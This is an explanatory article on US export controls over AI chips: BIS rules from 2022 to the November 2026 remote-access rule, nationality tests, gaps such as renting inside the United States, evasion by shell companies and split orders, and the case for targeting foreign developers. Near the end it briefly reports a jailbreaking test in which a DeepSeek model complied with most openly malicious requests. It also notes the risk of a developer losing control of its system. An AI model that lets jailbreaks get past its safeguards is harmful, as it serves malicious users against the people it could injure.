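# Nationality-based compute controls and the risk from domestic AI developers

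## Background: computing power, export licences and who counts as foreign

Nationality-based compute controls are government rules that limit access to the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI) according to whether the person or company seeking it is foreign. In the United States they are export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. They mainly target China. Since October 2022 BIS has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips away from Chinese companies, and in November 2026 it extended them to Chinese companies that rent such chips in other countries. The rules place few demands on domestic developers, meaning US-headquartered companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train their own frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Many writers on catastrophic risk from AI nevertheless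 think the danger lies inside those companies.

### Why governments control chips

"Compute" usually means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training, when a model learns from data, uses the most. Running the finished model uses additional compute, and that amount grows with the number of users. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments have found those harder to control. Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time.

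In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) turned this contrast into a general argument for governing AI through its hardware. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it uses thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. Sellers can exclude a buyer by refusing to deliver. Officials can count chips and add up their performance, so rules can set numerical thresholds. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the precision of those operations. Only a handful of firms can design the leading chips, fabricate them or build the lithography machines that print their circuits, so a government with influence over those firms has influence over nearly everyone who wants the chips.

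Cost further limits who can develop leading-edge AI. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimated that this cost grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and reported that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

The argument for governing compute is weaker at small scale. A specialised model, such as one built for a military task, may be dangerous even if its developer trained it on few chips. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same hardware, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Sastry and colleagues raised both problems themselves and advised governments not to regulate small-scale computing.

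Many AI companies rent their chips from compute providers, which are companies that rent out computing power over a network. This service is commonly called the cloud, or "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) in US rules. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use providers roughly as they use banks, which must verify identities and keep records so that the authorities can trace illicit money. The basic tool is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires a provider to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before serving it.

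Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for foreign customers only, and a duty to report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record large domestic customers too, so that the government could see risks arising at home. They also counted any company that supplies itself with computing power as a provider, since a developer could otherwise escape oversight by classing its own use as internal.

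### What an export licence covers

An export licence is permission from BIS to send a controlled item abroad or to release it to a foreign person. Most goods do not need one. The legal memorandum *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* describes the Commerce Control List, the central instrument, as a catalogue of more than 3,000 items that exporters may not send abroad, or to certain countries, without a licence. The list can include software and technical data as well as goods. The regulations generally do not cover information that its owner has published without restriction, so they do little to control open-source software.

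The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If an American firm ships AI chips to a distributor in Singapore, that is an export. If the distributor sends them on to Thailand, that is a re-export, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If a Thai company then sells them to a second Thai company, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Each step may need its own licence, although BIS says in its guidance that many items can be re-exported or transferred without one. The word "foreign" in the definition of a transfer is important for domestic developers, because a sale or rental between two parties inside the United States is neither an export nor an in-country transfer.

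Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers spoken and written exchanges, as well as any inspection of equipment that reveals the technology, so a meeting or a laboratory tour can require a licence.

The Control List sets licence requirements according to the item, but two other kinds of control can require a licence for something the list would otherwise let through. An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the item. Under the oldest examples, the "catch-all" controls on weapons, an exporter needs a licence for even an ordinary product if they know, or have reason to suspect, that it will help to make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An end-user control depends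 on who receives the item. The best-known example is the Entity List, on which BIS names companies and individuals that exporters may not supply without a licence. In December 2022 BIS added a number of Chinese AI chip firms with ties to the military to the list.

A single rule can combine end-use and end-user controls. Part 744 of the regulations, set out in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), restricts certain microprocessors both for military end uses and to military end users. The November 2026 rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without possessing them, combines them less obviously. BIS classes it as an end-use control because the licence depends on what a data centre will do with its chips. But the use in question is supplying large amounts of compute to companies from particular countries, so the exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are.

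These regulations can also apply to people because they are American. Part 744 requires "U.S. persons", including companies, to obtain a licence before they support certain activities, such as the production of specified chips in China. The requirement depends on who would benefit abroad and does not cover what U.S. persons build at home for domestic use.

### Four meanings of "foreign"

Everyday talk of "foreign" users hides at least four different tests, and one company can pass some and fail others.

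Location is the oldest basis for export controls. An item becomes an export when it crosses the border, whoever owns it, and BIS sorts destinations into country groups with different licence requirements. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sent there would be diverted elsewhere.

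The deemed export rule treats a person as belonging to the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to people with protected status, such as refugees, according to the University of Washington's staff guidance, *Deemed Export Rule*.

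Under a headquarters test, a company belongs to the country where it or its ultimate parent has its head office, wherever it operates. BIS applies this test to companies from Macau and from Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the test by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. The test also benefits American firms. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries does not apply to chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. For this requirement, BIS treats an American company's data centre in Malaysia as American.

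A firm's ownership and headquarters can be in different countries. For example, a firm with its head office in Singapore and no Chinese parent can be half owned by a Chinese investor. BIS tried to deal with such cases in September 2025 through the Affiliates Rule, which extended its end-user controls from listed companies to businesses that those companies own by 50 per cent or more. The trade press calls it the 50% rule, as in DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). BIS suspended the rule that November during a trade truce with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a business does not come under the same restrictions just because a listed company owns half of it. Ownership still matters to exporters and data centres, because the November rule requires them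 to look into direct or indirect Chinese ownership of their customers.

### Four users compared

This example shows how these tests work together for four hypothetical users of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 data-centre chip with a TPP score of almost 16,000.

An American lab owns 100,000 of these chips and keeps them in its own data centre in the United States. It has by far the most compute of the four, about 1.6 billion TPP. The export rules give BIS no grounds to examine how the lab uses the chips, because no chip crosses a border and no foreign company receives one. The form of KYC that Executive Order 14110 envisaged would not help either, because the lab is American and does not rent its compute.

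If a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 1,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre, it is the kind of user the November 2026 rule targets, because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A supplier would already have needed a licence to sell it the chips for the same reason, but renting used to be treated differently. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and repeated this in 2014.

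The new rule narrows that opening. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to such companies, either at one site or across linked sites. A thousand H100s total nearly 16 million TPP, but seven hundred total about 11 million, which is below the threshold. Whoever ships the chips must apply for the licence, unless the data centre takes on the Chinese customer later, in which case its owner or operator must apply. The subsidiary itself does not have to apply. Separately, chips going to Malaysia now need a licence because of their destination, unless they are going to a company headquartered in the United States.

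An American start-up that rents 1,000 chips from an American provider gets the same compute as the subsidiary. A nationality-based rule requires no further checks, however, once the provider knows that the customer is American. The provider has to learn something about every customer to identify the foreign ones, so even a rule aimed only at foreigners puts a small burden on domestic customers.

The last user is a foreign engineer employed at the American lab, say an Indian citizen on a work visa. Export controls apply here because of the engineer's citizenship, regardless of the number of chips. If the lab shows the engineer technology or source code that BIS controls for India, it has made a deemed export and may need a licence. Running a training job on the lab's chips does not in itself count as a deemed export. Much of what an AI lab knows is also not on the Control List. BIS removed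 the list's entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when it formally rescinded the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. If the engineer became a permanent resident of the United States, the deemed-export rule would no longer apply, even though the work and access would be the same. The government can still impose broader controls by specific order. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told a leading American developer to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States.

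So the subsidiary receives the closest scrutiny, the engineer some, and the lab and the start-up almost none. In a ranking by computing power, the lab would come first, with a hundred times as much as the subsidiary or the start-up, which would be level. Many threat models (accounts of who or what could cause a harm, with what means and by what steps) follow the ranking by computing power, because they start with what an AI system can do and therefore with whoever has enough compute to build the strongest one. Others start with the aims of a rival government, and on those accounts 1,000 chips at the disposal of a Chinese parent company may matter more than 100,000 in American hands. The present rules sort users by nationality, so they cover a dangerous capability only when it is in foreign hands or on its way there.

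## How the United States screens foreign users of AI chips

BIS decides which customers need a licence for AI chips and leaves chip sellers and data-centre operators to find out whether they are dealing with such a customer. In 2022 a seller mostly had to know a shipment's destination country, but since November 2026 a data-centre operator in Malaysia may have to know who owns its tenant's parent company. The table lists the main measures that BIS and the Commerce Department proposed or adopted over this period.

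| Measure | Whom it screens | Who does the checking | Threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip rule | Buyers in China | Chip exporters | Limits on a chip's calculating speed and connection speed | In force, with amendments |
| October 2023 chip rule | Buyers in more than 40 further countries, and Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere abroad | Chip exporters | TPP of 4,800 per chip, lower for dense chips | In force, with amendments |
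| January 2024 cloud proposal | Foreign customers of US compute providers | Providers and their foreign resellers | None for identity checks; large training runs for reports | Apparently never final |
| January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule | Buyers in most of the world | Chip exporters, with BIS counting quotas | 790 million TPP per country in the middle tier | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
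| January 2026 licensing change | Buyers in China and Macau | Exporters, recipients and testing laboratories | TPP below 21,000 per chip | Took effect 15 January 2026 |
| November 2026 remote access rule | Chinese-headquartered renters abroad | Exporters and data-centre operators | More than 12 million TPP | Took effect 19 November 2026 |

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

Under the October 2022 rule, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on how fast it calculated and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so BIS needed a way to cover goods that might never pass through the United States. It used the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made chip if its manufacturer relied on certain American technology or equipment, as practically all makers of advanced chips do.

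Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They did AI calculations as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the connection limit, so they were legal to sell. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the rule BIS issued in October 2023, dropped that limit. A chip now needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever its connection speed. A lower limit applies to small, dense chips, because a buyer could otherwise combine them to get the same computing power.

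To calculate TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,824 (989 × 16), more than three times the limit.

*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that BIS kept the licence requirement for all of China when the revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS also extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries from which it feared chips might reach China.

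The headquarters test dates from the same rule. Before it, a Chinese cloud company could buy H100s for a data centre in Singapore, since Singapore was not a restricted destination. The test made exporters consider where the buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. It applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which had 22 members in early 2025, including Russia, Iran, Haiti and Zimbabwe. China is the member with large AI companies, so "Chinese" below stands for the whole group.

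The test had one large gap. It applied to companies that acquired chips and left out those that rented them.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that dealt with renting directly. American compute providers would have had to establish the identity of every foreign customer and record the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to check who ultimately owned each customer and make their foreign resellers run the same checks. The proposal set no minimum amount of compute, so it would have covered even the smallest foreign account.

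Providers would also have had to report to the department when a foreign customer used their chips to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 had suggested a provisional threshold for such models of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (calculations) over the whole training run.

Comments closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The reporting duty lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, so the department could still revive them. The proposal is the only measure in the table that would have made providers check Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States.

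### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried a much wider scheme. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the first control on the weights of certain closed models. It divided countries into three tiers: about eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, the D:5 countries and Macau could expect refusals, and everyone else fell into a middle tier, where BIS would count chips against a quota for each country.

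The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the basic quota as 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances. The quota applied to countries such as India and Switzerland as well as to places that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspected of passing chips to China.

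Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and later replace it, and told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which, Morrison Foerster point out, left companies unsure about the parts that had only repeated older BIS guidance. When BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

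### Case-by-case review for China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed licence applications to send advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

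The conditions divide the screening among several parties. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must run know-your-customer checks on anyone who will use the chips remotely. The application must list remote users located or headquartered in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample of the chips before export.

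If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to half that number, 200,000, to China. The H200 calculates at the same rate as the H100, so those chips would total about 3.2 billion TPP, four times the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country. BIS may still refuse, and it expected only about a hundred more applications a year.

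The change left Chinese companies facing a stricter rule abroad than at home, because BIS kept the headquarters test's presumption of denial for those located outside China. A company in Shanghai can therefore have its application for H200s considered on its merits, while its subsidiary in Singapore should expect a refusal for the same chip.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

Some exporters had come to doubt whether the headquarters test still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide licence provision, which BIS had then promised not to enforce. BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test had applied since November 2023 and still did, for "all destinations outside the United States".

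In its guidance, BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026), this includes data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. The guidance applied to buyers of chips and did not address renters.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

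The rule that finally dealt with renting AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, and renting out computing time is none of these. In the new § 744.24, BIS therefore restricted the chips instead, with the restriction depending on whether the data centre that houses them gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS says it will decide licence applications case by case.

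A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre can rent out up to 758 H100s without exceeding the limit. At 16-bit precision, the limit equals 12,000,000 ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion operations a second (7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>).

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only part of that rating. If they average 34 per cent, they perform 2.55 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and need about 3.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or roughly twelve and a half years, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 50 per cent, they would need eight and a half years. To finish in 90 days at 34 per cent, a company would need about 38,000 H100s, fifty times the threshold.

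A company just below this limit could not train a frontier model in a useful time, but it could still do a lot with its chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That run would take about five months on 758 chips. A company below the limit could also run models it had trained elsewhere.

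The threshold is also based on the rate of computing, not how long it lasts. At 34 per cent of their rated performance, 10,000 H100s running for a weekend perform about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the data centre that rents them out needs a licence. If the same customer rents 750 H100s for a year, it gets almost fourteen times as much computing and no one needs a licence.

An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips across linked data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count those sites together, and whether to keep the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

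It is unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. In the preamble, BIS refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests that each customer has its own allowance. Morrison Foerster, however, describes a limit on what a data centre provides to such companies as a group. A cautious operator will use the combined total, because ten Chinese customers with a hundred H100s each have nearly 16 million TPP between them.

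The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a decision to avoid the facts, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking nothing. BIS requires suppliers to look into their customers' ownership, and places the same duty on foreign chip factories. A supplier that makes these checks and is deceived is in a much better legal position than one that never asked, but the Chinese customer gets the same access either way.

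The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply either. Morrison Foerster explains that a covered chip remains subject to the controls after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

When a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator has to apply for the licence, even if that company had no part in the original sale. A rental contract can therefore bring a company that has never exported anything under US export law.

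Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within a 90-day period ending on 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means losing access to new American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier remote access arrangements were legal could be challenged, so operators may dispute their liability for those arrangements.

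The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS does not think these pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends on how the customer uses the chips. This is harder for an operator to check than the customer's identity, because chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model.

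Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil require a licence, regardless of the number of chips or who the final users are. This requirement is separate from § 744.24. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The exemption for US-headquartered companies depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

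The exemption covers only this destination-based requirement, so an American cloud company that plans to rent more than 12 million TPP in its Malaysian data centre to a Chinese customer still needs a licence under § 744.24.

### Renting inside the United States

Some wording in the November rule could suggest that it also covers American data centres. BIS describes the chips as destined for data centres "wherever located", and it sets the 90-day deadline for "any data center" that serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

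The rule's operative terms, however, require a licence only for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, and the data centre rents them to the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, none of these has happened, because the chips never leave the country. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", and its account of later changes of use is also limited to them. The press release describes the target as data centres in third countries.

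Section 744.24 does not cover renting chips to a Chinese-owned firm inside the United States, at any scale. A supplier that needs a licence to rent a Chinese company 759 H100s in Malaysia could rent it 50,000 in Virginia without one. The phrase "wherever located" is best read as covering every foreign country, including those where chips otherwise need no licence.

The older rules do not fill the gap. BIS has long held that cloud computing falls outside the export regulations, and the new rule narrows that position without abandoning it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has taken a similar view of software that foreigners use remotely on an American server, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Under other laws, for instance, a provider may not knowingly support a foreign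 weapons programme, and the Commerce Department can issue an order to a single company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, but neither measure covers an ordinary Chinese commercial customer.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, including items in the United States. The bill went to the Senate, which does not appear to have voted on it. If it became law, BIS would still have to write the rules.

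### Shell companies, resellers and splitting

Physical smuggling evades all of these rules, but a company can also evade them without moving a chip. The headquarters test depends largely on what a customer discloses about itself. A Chinese group can have a nominee, such as a local lawyer, set up a company in Singapore with no parent on paper. The seller is supposed to look for hidden ownership or control, and to ask questions when it sees warning signs, such as a new company with no website placing a very large order. But it relies on corporate registers to find the group, and these may list only the nominee.

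A business can also fall outside the test without concealing anything. For example, the test does not cover a joint venture in Singapore that is half Chinese-owned but has no Chinese parent. The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, covered some of these ventures only from 29 September to 10 November 2025, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025). A Chinese company that really moves its head office and parent abroad also falls outside the test.

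A Chinese designer that cannot buy Nvidia's products might also use a shell company to have its own design made at a foreign factory. BIS requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the evidence shows otherwise. The November rule gives designers in countries subject to the licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

Resellers make it harder for a chip's operator to know who is using it. A Malaysian operator may lease servers to a cloud company in Singapore, which sells capacity to a software firm, which runs jobs for a laboratory in Beijing. BIS rules cover "indirect" access, so the operator needs a licence if it knows about the laboratory. But each firm deals only with its neighbours in the chain, and the operator may know only about its Singaporean tenant. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have helped by requiring American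 providers' resellers to identify their own customers, whether or not anything looked suspicious.

A customer can stay under the threshold by splitting an order. A Chinese company that wants 7,000 H100s could rent 700 from each of ten unrelated operators, none of which would exceed 12 million TPP. Together the chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about sixteen months at 34 per cent of their rated speed. Training a single model across ten sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly over slower connections. If the customer connected the sites, BIS might argue that they had become linked data centres, but the operators would probably not know about the connection. The customer does not need to connect the sites for work that divides into independent pieces, such as running a finished model for many users or testing many small ones.

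BIS does not directly observe these arrangements and depends partly on foreign governments to police them. In the November rule, it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the export control system. It also threatens to add the companies involved to the Entity List.

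## The case for concentrating on foreign actors

Supporters of controls that extend even to the tenants of a Malaysian data centre make three arguments for them. The adversary argument is that rival states would use frontier AI to do harm. The jurisdiction argument is that chips give Washington its only real leverage over developers in those states. The lead-time argument is that an American lead over China lets domestic developers slow down and make their models safe. Some supporters, including Anthropic, make all three, but the arguments have different premises and different consequences for domestic developers.

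### What rival states would do with frontier AI

BIS gave the government's version of the adversary argument in the November rule, writing that the computing power it restricts can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples were more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The list covers only things people do on purpose, not accidents such as a developer losing control of its own system.

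John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), called China "our foremost enemy" and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to it (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That is true only of the best chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been considering applications to sell China the H200 since January. Harvey (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

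The argument needs four premises:

- Frontier AI gives whoever controls it important military, intelligence and police powers.
- The Chinese government would use those powers against other countries or its own citizens.
- It can obtain them from Chinese companies, including private ones.
- Withholding chips prevents this, or at least delays it.

The premise about companies explains the headquarters test. If Beijing can demand whatever a Chinese firm builds, it matters little that the firm trained its model in Singapore.

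Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, defends these premises in detail. Authoritarian governments have needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic expects powerful AI to remove that limit. It cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. It reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and it expects a government that controls a new model to field new capabilities within weeks.

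The order in which countries reach a capability matters a great deal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and link software vulnerabilities without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to attack American infrastructure.

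Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, and how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. This is a good objection to the larger claims, but it is weaker against the list in the November rule, because a government can use a good model for espionage without achieving military domination.

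However, China would not need to lead in AI to do serious harm. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were at least several months behind American ones. A model that finds software flaws is still dangerous if it arrives several months later. Controls would give defenders more time to patch their systems, but China would eventually gain the same capability.

None of this implies that domestic developers are safe or should go unregulated. The threat from foreign adversaries is also a reason to regulate them, because a foreign agency that steals an American model's weights can skip the training that chip controls are meant to obstruct. Partly for this reason, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for companies that build advanced models to meet strong security standards. Anthropic also complains that Chinese labs distill American models by opening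 thousands of fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the answers. American companies can limit that only by checking their customers. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the company had stopped serving businesses anywhere that are majority-owned from restricted regions such as China. This private ownership test is broader than the Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended.

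Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies to any government. Amodei warns that fully automated drone forces could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. He proposes accountability rules for autonomous weapons. A critic in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* replies that Anthropic's work for American security agencies could help strengthen autocracy at home.

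### What American law can reach

Suppose a company in San Francisco and a company in Hangzhou each start training a dangerous model. Congress can pass a law that binds the San Francisco company, a court can order it to stop, a federal agency can write conditions into its contracts, and people it harms can sue. Almost none of these measures would work against the company in Hangzhou. But that company needs advanced chips, most of which come from the United States and its allies.

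The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose terms on firms whose business it can threaten, as two recent penalties show. According to its *News and Updates*, the Californian equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for shipping chipmaking machines through Korea to a blacklisted company in China. It also agreed to several audits, and the executives responsible no longer work there. In June the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying Huawei, the Chinese technology group. BIS's sanction against the Chinese customers was the blacklisting itself, which cuts off their supplies.

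Chhabra called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Controllability matters because Washington can restrict chips but cannot reduce the number of Chinese engineers or power stations. David Feith (2026), who served in both Trump administrations, told the Senate that talent, capital, energy, data and compute would all affect the outcome, and that China was strong in many of them, but he expected compute to be decisive.

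The same reasoning can favour renting chips to China over selling them. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, pointed out that a government has almost no influence over a chip once a foreign buyer has it, while a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time. They advised BIS against a blanket ban on renting to Chinese companies. They proposed that providers refuse large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, and said the government could widen the restriction if a serious danger appeared.

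American policy in 2026 was roughly the opposite. BIS eased sales of H200s to China, where no American provider can switch them off, and then placed restrictions on renting similar chips to Chinese companies elsewhere. BIS has to rely on the Chinese buyers to comply with the conditions on the H200 sales.

Heim and Egan's plan also depended on domestic oversight under Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report the results of their safety tests. Heim and Egan expected officials to learn about new dangers from American models first, and to tighten the foreign rules before Chinese companies caught up. President Trump revoked the order, which ended the reporting requirement.

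In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips to enforce safety rules at home and abroad. A government would let its own companies gather enough chips for a frontier training run only if they submitted to oversight. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. Belfield borrows the model from nuclear non-proliferation, but thinks chips have the advantage of a more concentrated supply chain. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers.

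The jurisdiction argument concerns the choice of tools. It explains why a government might use chip controls on a company in Hangzhou and ordinary law on one in San Francisco, but it gives no reason to think that the Hangzhou company is more dangerous. It also assumes that the government will use its powers at home, so it doesn't justify restricting chips abroad while leaving domestic developers to regulate themselves.

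### A lead as time for safety

Many people who worry about AI safety have warned against a race between developers, yet some of them support controls meant to keep one country ahead. When the newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei about this apparent conflict in 2025, he replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed", and that his worry was a race in which the United States and China were equally matched.

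The argument is that developers need time to test a powerful model and correct its faults. If a rival is close behind, they will be reluctant to take that time, and their government will be reluctant to make them. On this view, chip controls slow Chinese developers down, so American ones can be more careful.

If American developers are 18 months ahead, they can spend an extra six months testing a model and still release it a year before China has an equivalent. If they are only four months ahead, the same delay puts them two months behind. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

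Anthropic also argues that American leadership is safer in itself, because Chinese labs take fewer precautions. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results concern misuse by customers, so they are a poor guide to whether a developer could keep control of a much more capable system, which is one of the main things the extra time is for.

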